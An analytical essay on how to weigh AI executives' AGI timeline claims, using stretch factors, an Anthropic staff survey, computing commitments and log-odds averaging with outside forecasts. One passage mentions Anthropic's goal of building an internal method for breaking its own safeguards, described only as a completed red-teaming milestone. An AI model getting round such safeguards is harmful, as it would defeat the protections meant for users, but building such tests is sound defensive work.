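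The model fails if an unreleased system shows that the speed of progress has changed. If AI starts improving 20% faster, a milestone that was 36 months away arrives in 30, so an executive who learned of the change early could correct a three-year forecast by six months. Mythos Preview looked a little like such a case. Anthropic judged that the system's gains were above the earlier trend, but attributed them to something other than AI speeding up its own research. It held that view with less confidence than for any previous model.

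Two months later, the system card for Mythos 5 put its ability to do AI research "on the expected trendline". Anthropic may have redrawn the line to include Mythos Preview's jump, so this doesn't prove that progress had slowed again. Either way, Anthropic's staff had the news to themselves for only six weeks. An executive's inside knowledge goes out of date as each model is released. A forecaster who suspects that Hassabis based his October 2026 range on unreleased models should be able to see most of them by about May 2027, even if they take as long to release as GPT-4 did.

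### Training plans and computing orders

Executives know how good the next model is, what they plan to train after it, how much computing power they have ordered, and how much their models have gained from each increase in scale. This is a good reason to think that their advantage lasts longer than a few months, which is what we would expect if managers forecast best when their own decisions determine the outcome.

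Amodei told Patel that a data centre takes a year or two to build or reserve. Someone who knows a company's orders in December 2026 therefore knows roughly how much computing it will have until late 2028. After that, even an insider has to extrapolate. Amodei estimated that the industry was building 10–15 gigawatts of computing in 2026 and that this was tripling every year, which would make it about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At his price of $10–15 billion a gigawatt per year, the 100 gigawatts he expected in 2028 would cost $1–1.5 trillion, and the 300 gigawatts in 2029 would cost $3–4.5 trillion. An outsider can extrapolate the same trend and watch the data centres being built.

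Knowing how much computing a model will get is not enough to predict what it will be able to do. Amodei described the returns to computing as log-linear, meaning that each equal gain in performance requires multiplying the computing by the same factor. He thought that a company would improve its model only slightly by raising the share of its computing used for research from 50% to 70%, which would give it 1.4 times as much for training. Insiders know the exact figures for their own models, but outsiders can see the general pattern in published scores.

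The interview suggests that such knowledge can help executives predict what models will be able to do, but not necessarily how much work they will automate. About three years earlier, Amodei had told Patel to expect systems that would be hard to tell from a generally well-educated human in an hour's conversation. By the time of the interview, Patel thought he had been right. Amodei can't have seen the models of 2026 when he made the forecast, so it must have rested on his sense of how models improve with scale. But Patel had assumed that such systems would also automate large parts of white-collar work, and they hadn't.

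Other forecasts by insiders are mixed evidence on whether access helps. Hassabis's forecast for the Navier–Stokes problem, made 18 months ahead, was off by only about two months, presumably because he knew how DeepMind's own project was going. OpenAI knew its own training plans, yet it didn't expect significant discoveries until 2028 and made one in September 2026.

How much AI speeds up AI research could be the most important private figure for 2029, because the effect would compound. In February, Amodei estimated that coding models had made Anthropic's work 15–20% faster overall, up from perhaps 5% six months before, and he expected the figure to keep rising. If it doubled every six months, AI research would be moving at more than twice its normal speed by early 2028, but two rough estimates are far too few to establish a trend. By June, Anthropic had a stronger model but still rated it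 well below its human engineers.

Plans and orders therefore justify giving some extra weight to executives' claims about their own companies' models through about the end of 2028. They justify much less extra weight for claims about what AI in general will be able to do in 2029 or 2030.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

Employees see the unreleased models too, and most don't have to impress investors. *The AI expectations gap*, a survey published in October 2026 by Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, found that 91% of Anthropic's staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

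*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, describes its method. Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from all departments between 9 and 12 August. Later that month, the polling company Morning Consult put mostly the same questions to 10,980 adults who had signed up to answer surveys online, and weighted the answers to match the population. Both groups estimated when AI would be able to match a skilled expert at each of eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level discovery, whether or not anyone used it for them.

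The comparison isn't quite even, because only the public could answer "don't know", and 12–21% did, depending on the question. The researchers left those people out. Counting them as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery would lower the public's 39% to between 31% and 34%. When Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in late September, shortly after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, the public's figure rose to 44%. Neither the recount nor the rise comes close to closing the gap.

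The survey is fairly good evidence that executives believe what they say. If Amodei had invented his dates for investors, his staff probably wouldn't share his optimism in a private poll. More than half also thought that by 2030 AI could do at least 80% of their current work, which is an uncomfortable thing to believe about one's own job. Only 5% of American workers thought the same. But many employees own shares, and Anthropic chose to publish the results in the month it filed to go public.

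It is much weaker evidence that the staff are right, partly because 91% is the share of people who expect the discovery, not the probability they give it. Everyone who answered yes could have thought the discovery only 55% likely.

Selection could also explain the whole difference. People who expect AI to transform science soon have more reason to apply to Anthropic and to stay there. The odds that an employee expects a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 are 91 to 9, about 16 times the odds for an American adult, which are 39 to 61. If people who expect the discovery are 16 times as likely to end up working at Anthropic as people who don't, the gap would appear even if employees learned nothing from the job. That is quite plausible for a company with such a distinctive view of the future.

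Colleagues also influence each other, and they use the same models, read the same messages and hear the same chief executive. By the formula for effective sample size, a correlation of only 0.1 between their errors would make 1,334 answers equivalent to about ten independent ones.

The staff might still have learned something on the job. Sacher and colleagues found that 59% of them said AI let them finish suitable tasks in a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff half the working week. People with that experience could reasonably expect more from AI than occasional chatbot users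 would.

However, 박 reports that the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, even though the staff had access to better models. Most of their disagreement is therefore about how fast AI will improve, and a few months' early access helps least with that part of the forecast.

Experience inside Anthropic may be more useful for judging claims about adoption. DoNews' *Anthropic员工预测2030年AI将承担80%以上工作* (2026), a machine-written brief and so a weak source, quotes the company's economist Peter McCrory as saying its use of AI is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy. That lead is longer than any of the gaps in model access. But Anthropic builds the tools itself and its staff are unusually willing to use them, so its experience is better evidence of what a company can do with AI than of how soon an insurer or a hospital will do the same.

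The researchers asked all the employees about 2030, so nobody can score the employees' forecasts before then. They asked half of the public respondents about 2027 instead. Asking some employees the 2027 questions too would have given a first test within about a year.

A better comparison would be between industry staff and equally knowledgeable people elsewhere. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* found that the predictions of experts and the public already differed widely in 2024, which suggests that such a gap can arise without access to one company's unreleased models. In the LEAP panel, forecasts from people in industry hardly differed from those of other experts, though the industry group included people from outside the leading laboratories.

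### Whether Anthropic spends as if it believed Amodei

In February 2026, Patel suggested to Amodei that a company might be expected to buy all the computing it could if powerful AI were a year or two away. Amodei replied that Anthropic would go bankrupt if it ordered computing for a "country of geniuses" in mid-2027 and it arrived in mid-2028. Fortune (2026) reported this as a reason for Anthropic's more cautious spending plans, and a reader could easily conclude that the company had staked its survival on powerful AI arriving in 2027.

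In the transcript, Amodei was explaining why Anthropic had not signed up for $10 trillion of computing, an amount he said the world couldn't produce anyway. In a more realistic example, he considered buying $1 trillion a year of computing from the end of 2027. If revenue then came to $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company.

A little algebra shows what such an order would reveal. Let p be the chance that powerful AI arrives in time to pay for it, G the gain if it does and B the loss if it doesn't. The order is worth placing only if

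p × G > (1 − p) × B, or p > B ÷ (G + B).

If the gain equals the loss, the buyer must think success more than 50% likely to place the order. If the gain is four times the loss, the threshold falls to 20%. A buyer who cares especially about avoiding bankruptcy would require a higher probability. So placing the order would prove that the buyer's probability was high, but declining it proves only that the probability was below the threshold, which could be quite high.

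Amodei told Patel it was a "50/50 thing" that powerful AI would arrive in one to two years, or perhaps one to three, and put the chance within ten years at 95% or more. If the chance is the same every month, an even chance within two years implies 38% by mid-2027 and 97% within ten years, while an even chance within three years implies 27% and 90%. His short-range and long-range figures are therefore reasonably consistent, and in either case powerful AI would more likely than not arrive too late for a mid-2027 order.

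Amodei was even less sure about revenue. He thought trillions of dollars might follow powerful AI after one or two years, and could imagine it taking five. If there were an even chance of the money arriving quickly enough, the chance that the order paid off would fall to between 14% and 19%. Someone with Amodei's stated beliefs should refuse to bet the company on those odds. Patel correctly objected that the same caution would suit someone who thought the trillions were ten years away, so the refusal is almost no evidence of which view Amodei holds.

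Anthropic's actual purchases are more informative, though mainly about revenue. Its commitments had reached $750–800 billion by the time it filed to go public. Spread evenly over five years, the period Amodei used in his example, that would be $150–160 billion a year, or about two and a half times its annualised revenue in September 2026. A company growing as fast as Anthropic could expect to reach that much revenue without AGI, so the commitments don't imply any particular probability of powerful AI by 2027 or 2028.

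Amodei's statements were a better guide to Anthropic's revenue than the company's computing orders. He told Patel that Anthropic had begun the year with annualised revenue of about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold a year, but that its computing orders would not cover another year of tenfold growth. Growth at that rate would have brought revenue to about $50 billion in September, and it was actually about $65 billion. A forecaster who treated the orders as Anthropic's real forecast would have expected too little revenue.

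### Which statements to trust most

Executives make claims in interviews, essays, technical documents and legal filings, and they take more care in some of these than in others. This is how far a forecaster can rely on each, starting with the most reliable:

1. **Securities filings.** A false statement can lead to lawsuits, especially in the prospectus for a first share sale, and lawyers check the text. But filings rarely say when AGI will arrive, and they list every conceivable risk, so a mention of catastrophe is not a forecast of one. They are also tedious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, delayed his post on Anthropic's in order to read it and warned that "It repeats a lot."
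2. **System cards.** These give measurements of a named model, and outside groups such as METR test some of the same abilities. Anthropic also lists its corrections. After publishing the Mythos 5 card, for example, it corrected the summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. Greenblatt trusts the precise figures in these documents far more than Amodei's off-the-cuff ones. Their limit is that they describe models that already exist.
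3. **Written goals with a date and a test.** Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the wording of a goal set in February 2026, to build an internal method of breaking its own safeguards that was at least as good as all the participants in its public bounty programme. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of meeting it. It completed the goal on 6 October, a stretch factor of about 0.7. The company judged the result itself and controlled most of the work, but it could not quietly change the goal.
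4. **Essays.** The writer has time to define terms, as Amodei did for powerful AI in *Machines of Loving Grace*, and readers can hold them to the wording. Nobody checks the claims before publication, though, and the purpose is usually to persuade.
5. **Interview remarks.** Speakers improvise. Amodei moved from "one to two" years to "one to three" within a single answer, which shifted the end of his range from early 2028 to early 2029.

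Interviews have one advantage over essays because the interviewer can ask follow-up questions. Patel's persistence gave outsiders Amodei's doubts about how quickly revenue would follow powerful AI, and not only his dates for its arrival. Amodei may have to be more careful in interviews from now on. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a public company worth $1 trillion, and shareholders who lose money can sue over misleading remarks on a podcast as well as in a filing.

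## Applying the evidence to claims for 2027–2030

### How far to discount the newer claims

Marcus would ignore nearly all of the executives' dates. His best argument is that Musk's errors are always in the direction that raises his share prices, and interviewers seldom ask about his earlier errors. He also points to the two bets that Musk ignored. Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that the investor Damion Hankejh proposed raising the first bet to $10 million.

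Musk's silence is weak evidence, because neither sum matters to him and he might well ignore a critic even if he were sure of winning. A speaker's unreliability is also no reason to expect the opposite of what he predicts. A forecaster who disregards Musk's date is left with their own estimate, which may also be early. Marcus needs separate evidence that the milestone is far off, and he offers some, such as the models' tendency to make things up.

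Other sceptics focus on the technology, arguing that benchmarks contain only tasks a computer can grade, so high scores are weak evidence of how well AI does ordinary work. In 2025 they could add that no language model had produced a new scientific insight. The mathematical proofs of 2026 refuted the second argument, but the first still has some force because many of AI's best results are on problems where a computer can check the answer.

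Todd would extend executives' timelines, reading "six months" as six to 18 months. He argues that this rule would have beaten most outside forecasts over the past 18 months. But he tested it on short timelines, and extending a timeline assumes that the milestone will eventually be reached.

Greenblatt would trust precise written claims more than remarks. In his post for Redwood Research, he gives Anthropic some credit for publishing a prediction and asks it to add nearer milestones so that people don't have to wait until mid-2027 to learn whether it was right. Precision makes a claim easier to check but doesn't make it true, and Anthropic's date will probably turn out to be wrong. The commentary *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* expresses surprise that Jack Clark hadn't moved the date after Amodei's forecast about code fell short, but accepts that the date can't be ruled out.

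Greenblatt's alternative forecast was also wrong, because it expected progress to be too slow. He extrapolated METR's trend and expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, but METR had already measured that level in May. He based his 6% chance of powerful AI by early 2027 mainly on such trends, so it was probably somewhat low, even if powerful AI doesn't arrive by then.

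The fourth approach is to treat executives as one flawed group among several. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups by the year in which each reached a 25% chance of AGI:

| Group and date of forecast | 25% chance by | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders, January 2025 | 2026 | Incentive to hype, and too optimistic in the past |
| Metaculus forecasters, January 2025 | 2027 | Unusually interested in AI |
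| Samotsvety, a team of top superforecasters, 2023 | About 2029 | Also selected for interest in AI |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | About 2032 | Inconsistent answers, some already proved wrong |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 2047 | Little knowledge of AI |

80,000 Hours gives every group some weight and concludes that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility. It expects progress to be slower than the leaders say, "but maybe only by a few years". One objection is that the groups were answering different questions at different times, so their dates can't simply be averaged. Another is that "some weight" isn't a number. Both are fixable, and this approach needs no long record from any executive, so it is the best of the four to start from. Todd's stretch is still useful for one step, turning an executive's date into a probability. (He co-founded 80,000 Hours, so the two positions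 are not independent.)

### Outside forecasts in 2026

The executives' claims would now be combined with outside forecasts that disagree enormously.

| Forecast | Made | What counts | Dates | Approximate chance by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost of human labour | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, if it happens this century | 5% |
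| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 50% by 2047, if it happens this century | Similar |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | Four conditions, including general robotic abilities | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | 31% |
| AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | Better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown | 80% |

The last column is a rough conversion. The Metaculus figure assumes a straight line between the two published dates. For the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, the middle of the range is a 50% chance before 2028. Three more years should raise that to about 80%.

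LEAP's dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave that an 80% chance. After multiplying by that 80%, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until about 2057. If the annual chance were constant until 2039, the total by the end of 2030 would be about 7.5%. If the annual chance rises over time, as seems more likely, the total is lower, so 5% is a fair guess.

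The LEAP question is also about when most panelists will agree that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's readers had objected to this kind of wording before. Agreement could come well after the technology, especially when companies and critics use the term so differently.

Metaculus's forecasts also don't match the executives' claims. 80,000 Hours considers Metaculus's definition too strict because it includes robotics, and too loose because a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Metaculus's forecast dates moved two years later between early 2025 and February 2026, while Hassabis's moved earlier. The Metaculus forecasts were also made before the Navier–Stokes proof.

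Definitions can matter more than anything else in the table. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The second milestone also requires employers to adopt the machines, but that is unlikely to explain the 69-year gap between the two medians.

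The AI Futures Project changed its mind fastest. In August, it said its timelines had barely moved. It had estimated when an automated coder (AI so capable that a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI tools) would arrive from the length of tasks AI could do, the speed-up it gave programmers, and company revenue. The three methods gave similar dates, which the group took as a mildly encouraging sign.

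Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. By that they mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather have it without human researchers than have the best human researchers without AI. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

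Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, there was less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November. The group is still working out whether something changed very quickly or the model was wrong. Forecasters should take the update seriously, but the next estimate could reverse it because such a large change was based on a single estimate.

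### Hassabis's two to three years, worked through

What chance of AGI by the end of 2030 does Hassabis's October 2026 claim imply?

A stretch factor of 1 leaves his range at October 2028 to October 2029. A factor of 3 moves it to between October 2032 and October 2035, so the whole span runs from late 2028 to late 2035. The end of 2030 is about 4.2 years after he spoke. Taking the middle of his range, 2.5 years, AGI arrives in time if the stretch factor is no more than

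4.2 ÷ 2.5 = 1.68.

The forecaster then has to decide how likely each factor is. One reasonable choice is to treat equal ratios as equally likely, so that a factor between 1 and 1.73 has the same chance as one between 1.73 and 3. The chance of a factor up to 1.68 is then

ln 1.68 ÷ ln 3 = 47%.

Spreading the probability evenly between 1 and 3 instead gives 34%. The first choice fits the AI record better, since most of the known factors in that record are below 2.

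Some milestones take more than three times as long as promised, or never arrive. According to 澎湃新闻, Hassabis sees hard problems ahead but no insurmountable ones. Ford was presumably just as confident about driverless cars. Of the five AI claims with a usable stretch factor and the six famous claims about driverless cars and cultured meat, two already belong in this group, Ford's service and Musk's robotaxis. If Musk's AI milestone arrives by mid-2029, the other nine of the 11, or about 80%, will have arrived within three times the promised time. Multiplying the 47% probability from Hassabis's claim by 0.8 lowers it to about 38%.

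Now it can be combined with the outside forecasts by averaging log-odds, the logarithms of the odds. This treats a move from 1% to 2% as much larger than one from 50% to 51%. If h is the probability from Hassabis's claim, o the outside forecast and w the weight on Hassabis, the combined probability p satisfies

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = w × ln(h ÷ (1 − h)) + (1 − w) × ln(o ÷ (1 − o)).

In this calculation, w is the weight of Hassabis's claim in the average. His claim's effect on the forecast also depends on how far h is from o.

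Averaging LEAP's 5%, Metaculus's 31% and the AI Futures Project's 80% in the same way gives an outside forecast of 31%, which happens to match Metaculus. With a 25% weight on Hassabis, the same as each of the other three gets, the right-hand side is

0.25 × (−0.49) + 0.75 × (−0.80) = −0.72,

and p is 33%. A simple average of the four probabilities would be 38.5%, so the choice of method is worth about five percentage points. Log-odds also have a trap. If the forecaster fixes the stretch factor at 3, Hassabis's probability by the end of 2030 is zero, its log-odds are minus infinity, and the combined forecast is zero whatever anybody else thinks. Nobody should enter 0% or 100%.

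The next table gives the result at three weights, for the combined outside forecast and for two of its parts.

| Outside forecast used | 10% weight on Hassabis | 25% weight | 50% weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts alone (5%) | 6% | 9% | 15% |
| All three (31%) | 32% | 33% | 34% |
| AI Futures Project alone (80%) | 77% | 71% | 61% |

The weight on Hassabis hardly matters in the middle row, because his stretched claim and the outside forecast nearly agree. In the bottom row, giving him more weight lowers the forecast, because some outside forecasters now expect AGI sooner than even his stretched claim implies. Discounting an executive's claim can therefore mean expecting AGI sooner, though people usually assume the opposite.

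Changing one input at a time, and keeping the others at their central values, shows where a forecaster should spend their effort:

| Input | Values tried | Chance of AGI by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on Hassabis | 10% to 50% | 32% to 34% |
| Chance that AGI arrives within three times his dates | 60% to 100% | 30% to 35% |
| Stretch factor | Exactly 2, or exactly 1 | 23% or 44% |
| Outside forecast | LEAP alone, or AI Futures Project alone | 9% or 71% |

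Changing the outside forecast moves the result by 62 points, changing the stretch factor moves it by 21, and changing the weight on Hassabis's claim moves it by two. Debating how much to believe Hassabis is therefore mostly wasted effort until the forecaster has decided which outsiders to believe, and the forecaster can't decide that from the executives' record.

The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, but the group is publicly urging companies and governments to slow it. If there is a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to push AGI past 2030, the group's 80% becomes 64%, and the final figure falls from 33% to 29%.

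An estimate of about one in three is defensible, but reasonable inputs give anything from 9% to 71%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* sensibly advises planners to use forecasts to build scenarios instead of optimising around a single figure. It also suggests signs that should make planners reconsider longer timelines, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself, or automating more than half of AI research. Forecasters who write down such signs in advance will find it harder to explain them away.

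### Counting the same evidence twice

The calculation above treats Hassabis's claim as new information, but outside forecasters also follow the news, so adding his view to theirs counts part of it twice. Some LEAP panelists had used his Navier–Stokes prediction as strong evidence in their own forecasts. By the time the panel gave its AGI dates in spring 2026, its members could also have read his April remark that AGI within five years was very likely.

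The size of the error is easy to work out if the outside forecast already gives executives' dates a weight of v. Adding the claim with a weight of w gives it a total weight of

w + (1 − w) × v.

If a panel's forecast already gives Hassabis's claim a weight (v) of 20%, a forecaster who adds the claim at 25% gives it 40% in total. To give it 25% in total, the forecaster should add it at only (0.25 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20), or about 6%. Forecasting panels don't publish v, so the forecaster has to guess it from the reasons that panelists give.

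The Metaculus and LEAP forecasts both came before October, so neither can include Hassabis's latest change, from 3–5 years in June to 2–3 years in October. A forecaster using either one should adjust only for that change. Lifland and colleagues published in November and could have taken his new range into account, though they name METR's report as their largest single influence.

Double counting would be a bigger problem with Amodei's forecast. METR's estimate concerns the pace of progress at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues also extrapolate a graph of how much of Anthropic's research is automated, and use workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up. Amodei presumably relies on much the same facts when he predicts powerful AI. A forecaster who averaged his date with theirs would count evidence about one company's productivity twice. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much Claude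 helps them, both forecasts would be too early for the same reason.

The same problem affects agreement among methods. Lifland and colleagues list several simple extrapolations that put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Many of these depend on Anthropic's figures, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. The agreement of three methods in August did little to prepare forecasters for November's surprise.

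### Musk's 2027 and a narrower claim

Forecasters need little arithmetic to weight Musk's claim that AI will do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. He keeps giving much the same interval, so the weight should be near zero. *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (Jin, 2026) also reports Musk's own fallback date of 2028. Even that date implies a stretch factor of 1.75, because in August the end of 2028 was 28 months away and the end of 2027 was 16 months away.

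Converted in the same rough way, the outside forecasts imply chances by the end of 2027 of about 1% for LEAP's experts, 13% for Metaculus and 50% for the AI Futures Project, whose definition is very close to Musk's. Their average in log-odds is 10%. Treating Musk's claim as a 60% forecast with a weight of 10% would raise that average only to 13%.

So even if Marcus is right that Musk's forecast is worthless, he could be wrong to treat the outcome as close to impossible. A bet that somebody did accept is better evidence about the claim than Musk's word. Marcus and Brundage agreed that if AI can do at least eight of Marcus's ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. At those odds, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above 20 ÷ 22, or 91%. That is a bold forecast from someone who had recently left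 OpenAI, and unlike Musk's claim, it specifies odds, a list of tasks and a panel of judges. But the bet is two years old, and the sums are small enough that he may have accepted partly to make a point.

Schmidt's forecast of world-class AI programmers is a narrower capability claim, with a deadline of July 2027. It needs a test, and one possible minimum is for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time on METR's measure, although a world-class programmer can do much more. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert expected AI to reach this minimum by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037.

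Those dates look late. The best model's time horizon roughly doubled during the survey, and if Todd's forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 is right, the same pace would bring it to eight hours around April 2027. People who follow AI closely have also underestimated progress on narrow questions. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) scores predictions made in mid-January about what AI would do that year. By early March, the forecast for the length of software tasks already looked too low. Later, a prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal also seemed to have failed, although that case turned out to be more ambiguous.

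Multiplying Schmidt's two years by 1.2, the median for the settled AI claims, gives a date of roughly the end of 2027. Suppose the forecaster reads that as a 60% chance by then, and the LEAP panel's forecast is 30%. Raising the weight on Schmidt from 10% to 50% moves the combined forecast from 33% to 45%, a much bigger change than the same increase in weight made for Hassabis. The higher weight is justified here because the panel has repeatedly underestimated this sort of progress, and the trend is a reason to go higher still.

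### Questions to ask, in order

A forecaster who meets a new claim can go through these questions in turn. Some claims will drop out at the first.

1. Who is speaking, and would they have said the same thing anyway? If the speaker gives the same interval every year, use the outside forecast and stop. If they have changed their estimate, find out what changed it. It also helps to look for something nearer that they have promised. Hassabis's drug company, for instance, planned to apply for its first human trial by the end of 2026, though that would say more about how well he judges his own projects than about AGI.
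2. Is the claim about what AI can do or about how far people will use it? For an adoption claim, estimate the date of the capability first and then add time for companies to adopt it. A head of an AI company has no special knowledge of that second step.
3. How far ahead is the date? Within a year, a few extra months will often be enough, and an executive talking about their own company's models can deserve as much weight as all the outsiders together. For 2029 or 2030, use a range of stretch factors from 1 to 3 and give the executive no more weight than any other informed forecaster.
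4. How precise is it? If there is no test, write one down before estimating anything, and choose an outside forecast that uses a similar test. Where no such forecast exists, work out the answer under two definitions and keep both.
5. Where did the speaker say it? Move further for a dated goal in a company document than for a figure that came up in an interview. If the two conflict, use the document.
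6. Does the outside forecast already include the claim? Compare the dates, read the forecasters' reasons and check whether they used the same company's data. If they did, cut the weight on the executive. If the executive has only repeated an old date, cut it to zero.
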